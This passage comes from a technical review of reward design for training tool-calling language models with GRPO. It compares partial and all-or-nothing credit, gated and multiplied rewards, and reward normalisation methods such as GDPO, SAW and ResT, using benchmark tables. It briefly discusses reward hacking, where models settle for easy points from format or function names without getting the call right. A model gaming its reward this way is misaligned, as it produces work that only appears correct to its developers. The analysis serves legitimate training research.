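Overall accuracy fell with the coarsest reward on all three models, by 9.5 points on the smallest, 1.6 on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and 8.2 on Llama. Qian and colleagues conclude that finer rewards train models better, but the results in the individual columns are less uniform.

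At 1.5 billion parameters, the model wrote calls almost equally well under every version. But with the coarsest reward it became much worse at declining to call a tool, and did so in only 12% of the cases where none fitted. Accuracy on live items fell from 60.73% to 41.27%, probably for the same reason, since many live requests have no fitting tool either. The arithmetic about declining predicts the opposite, and the paper does not explain the result.

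The drop may have little to do with partial credit. When Qian and colleagues kept the original scoring but gave correctness less weight relative to format, irrelevance detection on the same model fell to 16.44%. When they added a reward for longer reasoning, it fell to 4.52%. Neither change made the scoring of calls coarser. This small model seems to start calling tools indiscriminately after almost any change to the reward, and the original version's better result may have been luck.

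Llama gives better evidence for partial credit. Its accuracy on non-live calls fell by 22 points as the reward went from finest to coarsest, with no lasting loss in irrelevance detection. The zero-advantage argument would explain this drop, because Llama got only 17.44% of those items right before training. But the smallest Qwen model started even lower, at 16%, and still reached 76.44% with the coarsest reward. So low initial accuracy can't fully explain Llama's drop, and an all-or-nothing reward for calls can teach a weak model a great deal.

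Qian and colleagues also plot the reward during training and find that it stays lower when the scoring is coarser. This would happen even if the models learned equally well, because coarser scoring gives less credit for a partly correct call.

The test may also have changed how much correctness counts relative to format, not just the granularity. The paper keeps the rest of the computation identical and doesn't mention adjusting the maximum total S_max, which is 5 for the Paris call. If S_max stayed at 5, a perfect call under the coarsest version would earn 6 × 1/5 − 3 = −1.8, and a wrong one would earn −3. The gap between them would shrink from 6 points to 1.2, barely more than the one point for format. Some of the damage could then come from giving format too much weight.

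### The opposite result at 7 billion parameters

Zhang and colleagues compared four rewards on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. In two of them, the model could earn 0.2 for the correct format, or 0.2 for the format and another 0.2 for the function name, even if the call as a whole was wrong. Their BFCL results, again in percent, were:

| Reward | Non-live | Live | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
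| All-or-nothing | 89.25 | 80.38 | 84.82 |
| 0.2 for format | 87.83 | 79.64 | 83.74 |
| 0.2 for format and 0.2 for function name | 88.54 | 76.61 | 82.58 |
| All-or-nothing, no required reasoning format | 87.63 | 76.24 | 81.94 |

The all-or-nothing reward scored highest in both columns. On live items, it beat the reward with both kinds of partial credit by 3.77 points. Most of that gap comes from the credit for function names, since credit for format alone lowered the score by only 0.74 points.

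This partial credit gives nothing for arguments until the whole call is right, whereas four of the five points for the Paris call in Qian and colleagues' formula come from arguments. On the Paris group, Zhang and colleagues' five scores would be 1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, so a call with one wrong value can score the same as a call with three. They therefore tested extra points for the parts that models learn most easily, and their result is little evidence about points for arguments, which are harder to learn.

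Their reward-hacking explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it directly by comparing the share of answers under each reward that had the right format and function name but the wrong arguments. If the model had settled for the easy points from format and function name, that share should be higher under partial credit. The non-live scores also fit the explanation poorly, since adding credit for function names raised them slightly, from 87.83% to 88.54%.

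In the last row, the model was not required to write its reasoning in the prescribed tags. This lowered the score on live items by 4.14 points, slightly more than partial credit did. Other parts of the reward therefore also produce differences of this size, so comparisons of rewards for the call itself need to hold the format rule constant.

Zhang and colleagues also trained models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters with the all-or-nothing reward. The 0.5 and 1.5 billion models improved only a little, while the larger ones gained substantially. This would be expected if small models seldom produce a fully correct call. The researchers didn't train the small models with partial credit, though, so it's not clear that the reward held those models back.

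### Points for arguments under the wrong tool

MATCH, from September 2026, comes closest to a direct comparison of all three designs. Liu and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the same 4,000 examples that Qian and colleagues used, with four answers per example and 15 passes over the data. They wanted to fix what they call leakage, in which a call to the wrong tool earns points because its arguments happen to match the reference.

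Leakage happens easily when the available tools resemble one another. A weather service might offer get_forecast, get_air_quality and get_pollen_count, all with the arguments city and date. A model that copies the city and works out the date will match most of the reference call whichever tool it picks. Liu and colleagues argue that correct arguments mean nothing if the tool is wrong. This is true for the user, since a pollen count is no use to someone who wanted a forecast, but it is less clear for training. A model that correctly turned "tomorrow" into 2026-12-07 did something worth reinforcing, even though it called the wrong tool.

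They trained with each reward twice, once using all the data in every pass and once using a curriculum that selects examples by their current difficulty for the model. The table shows overall accuracy in percent.

| Reward | API-Bank, all data | BFCL, all data | API-Bank, curriculum | BFCL, curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 60.47 | 53.91 | 64.82 | 57.38 |
| Partial credit (Qian and colleagues' reward) | 64.32 | 57.73 | 65.33 | 60.05 |
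| Gated | 66.67 | 59.62 | 72.19 | 62.87 |

The rewards rank in the same order in all four columns. Without the curriculum, partial credit beat all-or-nothing credit by 3.8 points on both benchmarks, and the gated reward added another 2.4 points on API-Bank and 1.9 on BFCL.

The second of these steps is small enough to be noise. On API-Bank's 597 test items, the model trained with the gated reward got 14 more right, nine of them at the third level. Its advantage on BFCL comes mostly from multi-turn items, where accuracy rose from 11.25% to 15.38%, while the live score hardly changed (75.26% to 75.48%). Qian and colleagues had reported 18.12% on multi-turn items with the same base model, data and reward as the 11.25% run. Liu and colleagues' rerun, which used somewhat different training settings, therefore scored 7 points lower, a larger gap than the one between the two rewards. They report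 a single figure per setting, without the spread over repeated runs.

It's also doubtful whether the gate caused the improvement. The gated reward has different weights from Qian and colleagues' reward and is stricter about arguments, since it requires all argument names to match and then all values. A clean test would remove only the condition on the tool name and keep the gated reward's scores and weights, but Liu and colleagues didn't run one. And if Feng and colleagues are right that the earlier reward scores argument names only when the tool name is correct, both rewards already had some kind of gate.

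The gate does not penalize extra calls, so a model that is unsure which of two tools is right can call both and still earn the full score.

The curriculum estimates each example's difficulty from the average reward of the model's recent answers to it. In each pass, the model trains on examples close to the average difficulty, plus some of the hardest ones. If the zero-advantage argument is right, this should reduce the need for partial credit, because it should leave fewer groups in which every answer fails. With the curriculum, the lead of partial credit over all-or-nothing credit shrank from 3.85 points to 0.51 on API-Bank, but only from 3.82 to 2.67 on BFCL.

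On API-Bank, the curriculum added 5.5 points with the gated reward, 4.4 with the all-or-nothing reward and 1.0 with partial credit. The model with the gated reward got 33 more items right, 27 of them at the third level, where accuracy rose from 41.98% to 62.60%. This gain depended on the starting difficulties, which Liu and colleagues normally set by having the untrained model answer every example 128 times. That takes about twice as many answers as 15 full passes of training. With random starting difficulties, accuracy at the third level was only 42.75%, and the overall score was 65.83%, slightly worse than with no curriculum. The difficulty estimates also depend on the reward, so under the curriculum, models with different rewards trained on different examples.

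Two further tests used the gated reward with its curriculum. In one, Liu and colleagues removed the levels one at a time and measured accuracy on API-Bank:

| What earned points | API-Bank accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing (untrained model) | 62.48% |
| Tool name only | 64.15% |
| Tool name and argument names | 69.51% |
| Tool name, argument names and values | 72.19% |

Rewarding the tool name alone is the clearest case of easy points. Overall accuracy still rose slightly, although it fell from 44.27% to 37.40% at the third level. More surprisingly, a reward that ignored argument values did 4 percentage points better than Qian and colleagues' reward, which counts them. Perhaps the model could already fill in most values once it chose the right tool and argument names, or perhaps the difference is more noise.

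The other test compared seven ways of dividing the points among the three levels. Accuracy ranged from 69.32%, with most weight on values, to 72.50%, with half the weight on the tool name. All seven beat the other two rewards, so the result doesn't depend on one choice of weights.

The full method, which combines the gated reward and the curriculum, improved on Qian and colleagues' published API-Bank results by 7.5 points for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 6.5 for Llama, but by only about 1 point for the two smaller Qwen models.

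### Multiplying the parts

Multiplication is another way to make one part of the score depend on the others. Liu (2026), in *ToolRLA*, a single-author paper about an assistant for investment advisors, defines the correctness of a whole sequence of calls as

$$R_{\text{cor}} = S_{\text{name}} \times S_{\text{comp}} \times S_{\text{acc}}$$

S_name is 0 if the model invents a tool name and 1 otherwise. S_comp is the fraction of required tools that the model called. S_acc is the accuracy of the arguments, which Liu measures by running the calls in a test environment, so the reward is only partly based on matching. If the only required tool is get_forecast and the model calls a different existing tool, S_comp is 0 and so is the product of the three scores. Their average could still be 0.67, because S_name is 1 and S_acc could also be 1.

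Liu trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and tested it on 500 real queries. With a binary success-or-failure reward, the assistant completed 82% of tasks and made errors in 21% of its tool calls. Adding the parts gave 80% and 22%, so this kind of partial credit was no better than none. Multiplying them gave 88% and 15%. (The paper's headline figure of 91% includes a further training stage on expert preferences, which the other two models didn't get.)

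The comparison between adding and multiplying is cleaner than the one in MATCH, since the two rewards differ only in how they combine the correctness scores. According to Liu, the model made up for wrong tools with good arguments when the scores were added. This matches the leakage argument, but the paper doesn't report how often each version chose a wrong tool.

Nobody else can repeat the experiment to check these numbers, because the test set is private. The error analysis covers 200 failures from that set, although a 91% completion rate on 500 queries would leave only 45. The product also determines only the correctness part of the reward, which has separate points for format and for using few steps. If a task needs one call, a single call to the wrong tool earns the same total of 2 as the right call followed by a redundant one. The first earns 1 for format, 0 for correctness and 1 for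 efficiency, and the second earns 1, 1 and 0.

### Becoming stricter during training

If partial credit helps a weak model but leads a stronger one to keep making partly correct calls, a natural solution is to start with a lenient reward and make it stricter during training. *Tool Zero* (Zeng, Ding and colleagues, 2025) does this with Qwen2.5 base models, which have had no instruction tuning.

Their lenient reward is cruder than any of the rules so far. It splits the model's call and the reference into pieces at brackets, commas, quotation marks and equals signs, then finds the fraction of the reference's pieces that appear in the model's call. Subtracting 0.5 gives a score from −0.5 to 0.5. The Paris reference has seven pieces: the tool name, three argument names and three values. The London call contains six of them and scores 0.36. A call to another tool with the right arguments gets the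 same score, because this reward gives credit for arguments even when the tool is wrong.

The strict reward is 1 if the parsed call equals the reference and 0 if not, with a bonus of 0.3 for correct use of several tools and a deduction of 0.3 for each wrong value. The reward at training step t is a blend of the two:

$$R_{\text{tool}} = \sigma \cdot r_{\text{strict}} + (1 - \sigma) \cdot r_{\text{lenient}}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\kappa (t - m)}}$$

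The midpoint m is the step at which the strict and lenient rewards count equally, and κ sets how abruptly the weight shifts between them. In the main runs, m was 25 and κ was 0.1, so the strict reward's weight rises quickly, from 8% at the start to 50% at step 25 and 92% at step 50.

Zeng and colleagues tried midpoints of 0, 25, 50 and 100. A midpoint of 25 worked best, and later ones did worse, which they attribute to reward hacking, citing Zhang and colleagues. A gradual change also worked better than an abrupt one. In their ablation on the 7-billion-parameter model, the changing reward raised overall BFCL accuracy from 59.96% with ordinary GRPO to 62.54%. They don't say which reward the ordinary version used, so this gain doesn't show that the changing reward is better than either partial or all-or-nothing credit. The midpoint test is more informative because it shows that a little partial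 credit at the beginning helped, but more of it hurt.

### How far the results conflict

The next table lists the direct comparisons between partial and all-or-nothing credit. The scores come from different tests, so they can be compared only within a row.

| Source | Model | Training data | What earned partial credit | All-or-nothing | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qian and colleagues | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 4,000 examples | Names and values | 36.72 | 46.20 |
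| Qian and colleagues | Qwen2.5 3B | 4,000 examples | Names and values | 51.40 | 52.98 |
| Qian and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B | 4,000 examples | Names and values | 35.95 | 44.10 |
| Liu and colleagues (MATCH) | Qwen2.5 7B | 4,000 examples | Names and values | 53.91 | 57.73 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | About 70,000 examples | Format and function name | 84.82 | 82.58 |
| Liu (ToolRLA) | Qwen3 14B | Over 10,000 queries | Tools and arguments, added | 82 | 80 |

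Partial credit does better in the rows with smaller models, but model size can't explain why the two experiments on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had opposite results.

Different definitions explain part of that conflict. Zhang and colleagues gave no credit for individual arguments, so their experiment doesn't contradict a benefit from such credit. The papers also use their terms differently. Qian and colleagues' coarsest reward still gives separate credit for format, so it resembles the version that Zhang and colleagues count as partial credit for format. That version scored about 1 point below the pure all-or-nothing reward.

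The tests also measured different things. Zhang and colleagues' BFCL scores cover single-turn requests that need at least one call. They leave out multi-turn tasks and irrelevance detection, where the smallest Qwen model lost most of its accuracy. The scores therefore don't measure whether partial credit made the model better or worse at declining to call a function.

Data is probably the largest remaining difference. With an all-or-nothing reward on the same base model, Zhang and colleagues reached 89.25% on non-live calls and Liu and colleagues reached 77.50%. This gap of almost 12 points is larger than any difference between rewards in Zhang and colleagues' table. Zhang and colleagues' training curves cover about 140 steps of 1,024 examples, or roughly two passes through 70,000 examples, while Liu and colleagues made 15 passes through 4,000. Under an all-or-nothing reward, a model learns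 nothing from an example when all its answers fail. With 70,000 examples it still has plenty of others to learn from, but with only 4,000 the loss matters more, so partial credit helps more.

This would reconcile most of the results, but it is a guess. The two teams also used different prompts and data mixtures, and neither varied the number of examples while comparing rewards. The simplest test would be to train the 7-billion-parameter model on all 70,000 examples with Qian and colleagues' partial credit for arguments, but none of these papers includes that test.

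## Weighting and normalising the parts of the reward

Most of the rewards compared so far add a format reward to the score for the call. GRPO uses only the sum, so a point for putting the reasoning inside the right tags counts the same as a point for passing the right city as an argument. The number of points available for each part therefore affects training even when the rules for earning them stay the same.

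### A wrong city or a missing tag

Qian and colleagues score the call from −3 to 3 and the format as 0 or 1. In one experiment they narrowed the call's range to −1 to 1. The table shows the scores under both versions for four answers to the Paris request, with each answer's advantage in brackets.

| Answer | Correctness from −3 to 3 | Correctness from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right call, right format | 3 + 1 = 4 (+1.41) | 1 + 1 = 2 (+1.30) |
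| city="London", right format | 1.8 + 1 = 2.8 (−0.13) | 0.6 + 1 = 1.6 (+0.56) |
| Right call, reasoning tags missing | 3 + 0 = 3 (+0.13) | 1 + 0 = 1 (−0.56) |
| city="London", reasoning tags missing | 1.8 + 0 = 1.8 (−1.41) | 0.6 + 0 = 0.6 (−1.30) |

On the wide scale, the right call without tags does slightly better than the tagged call for London, the wrong city. On the narrow scale, the London call does better, and training makes it more likely.

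*Two is better than one* (2026), which combines two rewards on mathematics problems, gives the general rule that when training adds two rewards and then normalizes the sum, the one whose scores vary more outweighs the other by the ratio of their standard deviations. In the table, format has a standard deviation of 0.5, while correctness has 0.6 on the wide scale and 0.2 on the narrow one.

The trade-off also depends on the number of arguments in the call, since a wrong value lowers the reward less when there are more of them. On the wide scale, a wrong value lowers the reward more than losing the format point does in calls with up to three arguments, by the same amount in calls with four, and less in longer calls. On the narrow scale, a wrong value always lowers the reward less than a missing tag does.

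But the scale matters only when both parts vary within a group. If all four answers have the right format, both scales give the same advantages.

### Changing the scale during training

Qian and colleagues expected format to be easier to learn than correct arguments, so they tried emphasizing it early and correctness later. They compared three versions with the original:

- **Equal maximum:** correctness runs from −1 to 1 throughout, so its maximum equals that of format.
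- **Abrupt switch:** the same for the first 30 steps, by which time the format reward had usually risen a lot. After that, correctness returns to its full range and the format reward drops to half a point.
- **Gradual shift:** both parts start with a range of −2 to 2. By the end, correctness runs from −3 to 3 and format from −1 to 1.

The first row below gives the difference between the best and worst possible scores for correctness, then for format. The other rows give percentages on BFCL v3.

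| | Original | Equal maximum | Abrupt switch | Gradual shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness : format | 6 : 1 | 2 : 1 | 2 : 1, then 6 : 0.5 | 4 : 4, moving to 6 : 2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, overall | 46.20 | 39.47 | 38.85 | 45.71 |
| – non-live calls | 77.96 | 78.56 | 77.96 | 78.31 |
| – irrelevance detection | 56.44 | 16.44 | 10.61 | 57.20 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, overall | 52.98 | 51.76 | 50.66 | 53.81 |
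| – non-live calls | 81.58 | 81.50 | 80.62 | 81.44 |
| – irrelevance detection | 84.85 | 78.07 | 76.42 | 88.82 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, overall | 44.10 | 42.47 | 41.33 | 46.85 |
| – non-live calls | 74.38 | 67.77 | 65.54 | 83.00 |
| – irrelevance detection | 62.23 | 59.56 | 57.59 | 59.37 |

Qian and colleagues conclude that correctness should have the larger weight, and that gradual changes work better than abrupt ones. The first conclusion is hard to reconcile with the ranges they report. The gradual version starts with equal ranges, and correctness doesn't reach the 2 : 1 ratio of the equal-maximum version until two thirds of the way through training. Even at the end, the ratio is half that of the original version. If a low weight for correctness were the problem, the gradual version should have done worst, but it scored highest on two of the three models.

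The evidence against abrupt changes is also weak. The abrupt version was identical to the equal-maximum version for the first 30 steps and finished within 1.2 points of it on all three models, so the switch itself may have had very little effect.

On the smallest model, nearly all the drop is in irrelevance detection, as it was when Qian and colleagues made the scoring coarser. It's hard to see how the scale could cause this. When the reference is a plain reply, an answer that makes an unnecessary call normally loses both the format point and the correctness points. The group then contains only two different totals, which GRPO turns into the same advantages on any scale. I trust Llama's 8.6-point gain on non-live calls from the gradual shift more, though it is also a single reported figure.

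### When only one part still varies

Qian and colleagues also tried adding a third part to reward longer reasoning, equal to the number of reasoning tokens divided by 512 and capped at 1. Overall accuracy fell from 46.20% to 33.23% on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 52.98% to 48.89% on the 3-billion one, but rose slightly on Llama, from 44.10% to 44.98%. Raising the target length during training gave lower accuracy than the fixed target on all three models.

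A length reward worth only one point out of five can still have a large effect. Suppose all four answers in a group are perfect and their reasoning runs to 200, 210, 220 and 230 tokens. Their length rewards differ by less than 0.06, but because nothing else varies, GRPO scales that difference up to advantages from −1.34 to +1.34, about as large as the advantages for getting the city right. Cutting the length reward to a tenth of its size would leave these advantages unchanged.

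*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports this effect in agents trained with GRPO and an extra reward for prediction. Varying that reward's coefficient over a tenfold range did not consistently change the size of the advantages, and training collapsed every time.

### GDPO: normalize first, then add

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, object to adding the parts first because very different answers can end up with the same total. Their method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization, changes the order:

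1. Score each answer separately on every part, here correctness and format.
2. For each part, subtract the group's mean and divide by the group's standard deviation.
3. Add the normalized parts, with weights if some matter more than others.
4. Normalize these sums again over the whole batch, meaning all answers to all requests in that training step.

For answer j to request i, with n parts, steps 2 and 3 are:

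$$A^{(i,j)} = \sum_{k=1}^{n} w_k \, \frac{r_k^{(i,j)} - \operatorname{mean}(r_k^{(i,1)}, \dots, r_k^{(i,N)})}{\operatorname{std}(r_k^{(i,1)}, \dots, r_k^{(i,N)})}$$

In this example, a hotel booking has four arguments, and one wrong value lowers the reward by the same amount as bad format. In the group below, answers B and D have the wrong number of nights, and C has the right call but no reasoning tags. The GDPO columns show the values before step 4.

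| Answer | Correctness | Format | GRPO advantage | GDPO, correctness | GDPO, format | GDPO, sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | +1.73 | +1.00 | +0.58 | +1.58 |
| B | 2 | 1 | −0.58 | −1.00 | +0.58 | −0.42 |
| C | 3 | 0 | −0.58 | +1.00 | −1.73 | −0.73 |
| D | 2 | 1 | −0.58 | −1.00 | +0.58 | −0.42 |

GRPO gives B, C and D the same advantage because each totals 3. GDPO penalizes C most because only C got the format wrong, while both B and D got the booking wrong. If D had made C's mistake instead, the GRPO column would stay the same, but GDPO would give B −0.73 and C and D −0.42 each.

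*BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, proves in general that adding rewards before normalizing maps different combinations to the same advantage, while normalizing first usually gives them different advantages. That distinction may not be desirable. If a designer deducts one point each for a wrong value and a missing tag so that they count as equally bad, GRPO preserves that balance. Under GDPO, the relative penalty depends on which mistakes the other answers made. The chosen reward ranges also stop mattering. In the Paris group, the London call with tags and the right call without them both get 0, whether the maximum correctness reward is 3 or 1. Making correctness count for more therefore requires changing the weights in step 3.

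GDPO doesn't separate every case either. Liu and colleagues give the example of three answers that score 1, 1 and 0 on one part of the reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. All three totals are 1, so GRPO gives each answer an advantage of zero. GDPO with equal weights does the same, because the advantages from the two parts are exact opposites and add up to zero. Liu and colleagues state that GDPO would give non-zero advantages, but with equal weights this is true only of each part before the two are added.

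### GDPO's tool-calling results

Liu and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models for 100 steps with Qian and colleagues' reward, data and settings. They repeated each run five times, which is rare in papers on these rewards. The table gives the mean BFCL v3 scores, in percent.

| Model and method | Live | Non-live | Multi-turn | Average | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, untrained | 37.89 | 15.63 | 0.12 | 17.88 | 4.74 |
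| 1.5B, GRPO | 50.63 | 37.87 | 2.04 | 30.18 | 76.33 |
| 1.5B, GRPO without standard deviation | 47.19 | 39.11 | 1.47 | 29.26 | 0 |
| 1.5B, GDPO | 55.36 | 40.58 | 2.50 | 32.81 | 80.66 |
| 3B, untrained | 63.57 | 30.75 | 1.38 | 31.90 | 58.37 |
| 3B, GRPO | 69.23 | 45.24 | 3.14 | 39.20 | 81.64 |
| 3B, GDPO | 71.22 | 46.79 | 4.59 | 40.87 | 82.23 |

GDPO beat GRPO in every column, by 2.6 points on average for the smaller model and 1.7 for the larger.

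The third row has the most surprising result. The model was trained with a version of GRPO that subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and it learned to make calls but never learned the format. Liu and colleagues attribute this to instability. Another possible reason is that the format differences were too small. If a group has three perfect calls in the wrong format and one in the right format, the totals are 3, 3, 3 and 4, and the best answer's advantage without the division is only 0.75. If a group has one perfect call and three worthless ones, all in the same format, the best answer's advantage is 4.5. Dividing by the standard deviation makes both advantages 1.73.

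It's unclear how much of GDPO's gain comes from separating the parts, because step 4 also changes training. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) calculates the effect of that step with a single reward, where there are no parts to separate. If only M of the B groups in a batch have any variation in reward, GDPO's advantages are √(B/M) times as large as GRPO's, or twice as large when 128 of 512 groups vary. Liu and colleagues found that GDPO sometimes failed to converge without step 4, but their tool-calling comparison doesn't include GRPO with that step added.

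*What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of lessons from training runs, describes four attempts with GDPO variants, none of which beat a single combined reward. One crashed or became unstable and another ran out of memory, so the attempts aren't a fair test. The book advises rewarding secondary properties such as format only when the answer is correct.

Liu and colleagues give similar advice based on mathematics problems, where they rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for correct answers and for staying under 4,000 tokens. Halving the weight of the length reward barely changed how often answers ran over, because keeping answers short was much easier than getting them right. Giving the length reward only when the answer was correct raised the accuracy of the model trained with GDPO on AIME competition problems from 53.1% to 57.7%, although the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. The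 tool-calling equivalent would reward format only if the call is right, so a model that seldom gets the call right would seldom receive the format reward.

### SAW: more weight for whatever is still unlearned

GDPO treats large and small differences alike. If three calls score 3 and the fourth scores 2.7 because of a surplus argument, the correctness advantages are the same as if the fourth had scored −3. He, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *SAW*, regard such leftover differences in a nearly learned part as noise. Their Stage-Aware Dynamic Weighting recomputes the weight of each part at every training step, from its standard deviation σ and mean μ over the whole batch:

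$$\text{CV}_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\mu_k}, \qquad \omega_k = \frac{\text{CV}_k}{\text{CV}_1 + \dots + \text{CV}_n}$$

CV is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. Because it needs a positive mean, He and colleagues first shift the correctness reward to run from 0 to 6. Suppose the shifted reward has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, and 10% of answers have the right format. The coefficients are 0.2 for correctness and 3 for format, so format gets 94% of the weight. Once 90% of answers have the right format, its share falls to about 63%. GRPO applies the weights to the rewards before summing them, while GDPO applies them to the normalized parts.

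In the 1.5-billion-parameter run that He and colleagues plot, correctness leveled off by step 25 to 30, while the format reward stayed near zero until then and rose afterwards. Qian and colleagues assumed the reverse order. How well the models followed the format before training may explain the difference. In Liu and colleagues' table, the untrained 3-billion model gets the format right 58% of the time and the 1.5-billion model 5%. At 5%, most groups contain no well-formatted answer, so the model learns nothing about format from them.

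He and colleagues also compared SAW with a method that sets the weights by computing a separate gradient for each part. Overall accuracy on their selection of BFCL v4 tasks was:

| Method | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 31.25 | 34.57 |
| GRPO | 32.55 | 36.27 |
| GRPO with gradient-based weights | 33.41 | 35.60 |
| GRPO with SAW | 33.53 | 36.35 |
| GDPO | 33.82 | 35.58 |
| GDPO with gradient-based weights | 33.93 | 36.43 |
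| GDPO with SAW | 34.02 | 36.62 |

SAW raised the score in all four pairings, but by no more than about one point. The smallest gain, 0.08 points for GRPO on the larger model, amounts to about three of the 3,331 test cases. The scores average four evaluations, which doesn't reduce differences between training runs. GDPO on its own scored higher than GRPO on the smaller model but lower on the larger, so Liu and colleagues' result replicates here only on the smaller model. SAW's clearest advantage is that it added less than 3% to the time per training step, while the gradient-based weights added 159% to 189%.

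### ResT: weighting tokens instead of rewards

All the methods described so far give each answer one advantage and apply it equally to every token. *ResT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the single advantage but multiplies it by a weight that depends on the token's role: format tag, tool name, argument or reasoning.

The starting weights come from entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about its next token. Entropy is usually low for tags and tool names and high for reasoning. Lin and colleagues derive an upper bound on the variance of the training update, in which high-entropy tokens contribute more, then choose weights that minimise the bound. In practice, each region's weight is roughly inversely proportional to its average entropy. During training, tool names keep the maximum weight, tags lose weight, and arguments and reasoning gain it. Finally, the method rescales the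 weights to average 1.

Suppose an answer has 60 tokens for reasoning, 10 for tags, 5 for the tool name and 25 for arguments. With weights of 0.5, 2, 2 and 1.5 respectively, reasoning accounts for 31% of the total weight, compared with 60% under equal weights. Unequal weights generally change the average direction of the update as well as its variance, although Lin and colleagues describe the reweighted update as unbiased.

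They trained Qwen3 models on the same mix of 4,000 examples that Qian and colleagues used. The results are in percent:

| Test and method | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| API-Bank, untrained | 47.57 | 66.33 | 63.32 |
| API-Bank, GRPO | 63.65 | 65.33 | 66.50 |
| API-Bank, ResT with constant weights | 61.14 | 67.84 | 65.83 |
| API-Bank, ResT | 64.99 | 68.68 | 70.69 |
| BFCL multi-turn, untrained | 8.62 | 48.00 | 33.00 |
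| BFCL multi-turn, GRPO | 14.50 | 41.62 | 36.00 |
| BFCL multi-turn, ResT | 16.00 | 50.38 | 40.13 |

ResT's headline gain of 8.76 points is for the 4-billion-parameter model on multi-turn tasks, where GRPO had made the model worse. Its gain over the untrained model was 2.4 points. On single-turn calls, ResT did not consistently beat GRPO. With constant weights, it did worse than plain GRPO on API-Bank for two of the three models, so the weight schedule seems to explain the benefit better than the entropy argument does.

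Lin and colleagues multiply the whole reward by a factor that shrinks as training proceeds. In the printed formula, this factor applies equally to correctness and format, so it cancels when GRPO divides by the standard deviation and should make practically no difference. Yet in an ablation, removing it lowered API-Bank accuracy by 0.8, 4.5 and 6.5 points on the three models. Either the code differs from the formula, or the scores are so noisy that two nearly identical training runs can differ by that much.

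### Which results are comparable

GDPO and SAW use Qian and colleagues' matching formula unchanged, with the same data. ResT uses the same three matching scores, but as a fraction from 0 to 1 with its own weight for format. All three therefore test the weighting and not a new way of scoring calls. Even so, ordinary GRPO on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model gave very different results in three of the papers:

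| Source | Live, before and after | Non-live, before and after | BFCL version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qian and colleagues | 35.58 → 60.73 | 16.00 → 77.96 | V3 |
| Liu and colleagues (GDPO) | 37.89 → 50.63 | 15.63 → 37.87 | V3 |
| He and colleagues | 48.78 → 50.26 | 30.92 → 32.81 | V4 |

The newer benchmark version may account for part of the scores in the last row. The first two rows have almost the same starting scores, but their final scores are 40 points apart on non-live items, and Liu and colleagues don't explain why. Each paper's scores should therefore be compared only with that paper's baseline.

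Llama 3.2 3B is an exception, because the GRPO scores that Lin and colleagues list for it are identical to those Qian and colleagues published. Against that shared baseline, ResT and the gradual shift come out almost level:

| Llama 3.2 3B on BFCL | GRPO, original scale | Gradual shift | ResT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-live calls | 74.38 | 83.00 | 83.19 |
| Live | 56.86 | 61.00 | 61.53 |
| Multi-turn | 1.37 | 3.38 | 3.50 |
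| Irrelevance detection | 62.23 | 59.37 | 66.56 |

ResT is clearly ahead only on irrelevance detection. On the other three measures, rescaling two numbers during training did about as well as weighting every token by its role.

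## Whether a matching reward teaches more than copying the reference

All the matching rewards described so far need a reference call for every example. Anyone who has those calls could instead use supervised fine-tuning, which takes much less compute because the model doesn't have to generate answers during training. A matching reward is therefore worth using only if the model learns something from it that it wouldn't learn by copying the same calls.

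### What the reward could add

Let x be a request, y* its stored reference answer and y₁ to y_N the model's own answers. If π(y | x) is the probability that the model writes y, then each training step increases one of these quantities (leaving out GRPO's limits on how fast the model changes):

$$\text{fine-tuning: } \log \pi(y^* \mid x) \qquad\qquad \text{GRPO: } \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i \log \pi(y_i \mid x)$$

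A_i is the advantage of answer i. Only GRPO learns from answers that the model wrote itself.

The biggest potential benefit of a matching reward is that the model can choose its own reasoning. Datasets such as xLAM contain calls without reasoning, so fine-tuning must either leave reasoning out or copy it from another model.

The reward doesn't depend on argument order, so the model doesn't have to learn an arbitrary one, but this doesn't help it choose the right values, such as the correct city. GRPO trains on the model's own outputs, including its mistakes, and with partial credit it can penalize some mistakes more than others.

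Fine-tuning has the advantage of giving the model the right answer even when the model would almost never find it by itself.

### Large and small wins for the reward

Qian and colleagues compared the two methods on the same 4,000 examples. The table gives overall accuracy on BFCL v3, in percent.

| Model | Untrained | Fine-tuning | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 19.41 | 40.67 | 46.20 |
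| Qwen2.5 3B | 33.04 | 41.97 | 52.98 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.97 | 36.53 | 58.38 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 22.09 | 44.16 | 44.10 |

The 7-billion-parameter model has the largest gap between GRPO and fine-tuning, almost 22 points, partly because fine-tuning made it worse than no training. On two other tests, the drop caused by fine-tuning accounts for nearly the whole gap. API-Bank accuracy was 62.48% untrained, 47.07% with fine-tuning and 64.66% with GRPO. On Bamboogle, a set of questions that the model answers using web search, the scores were 69.6% untrained, 30.4% with fine-tuning and 72.0% with GRPO.

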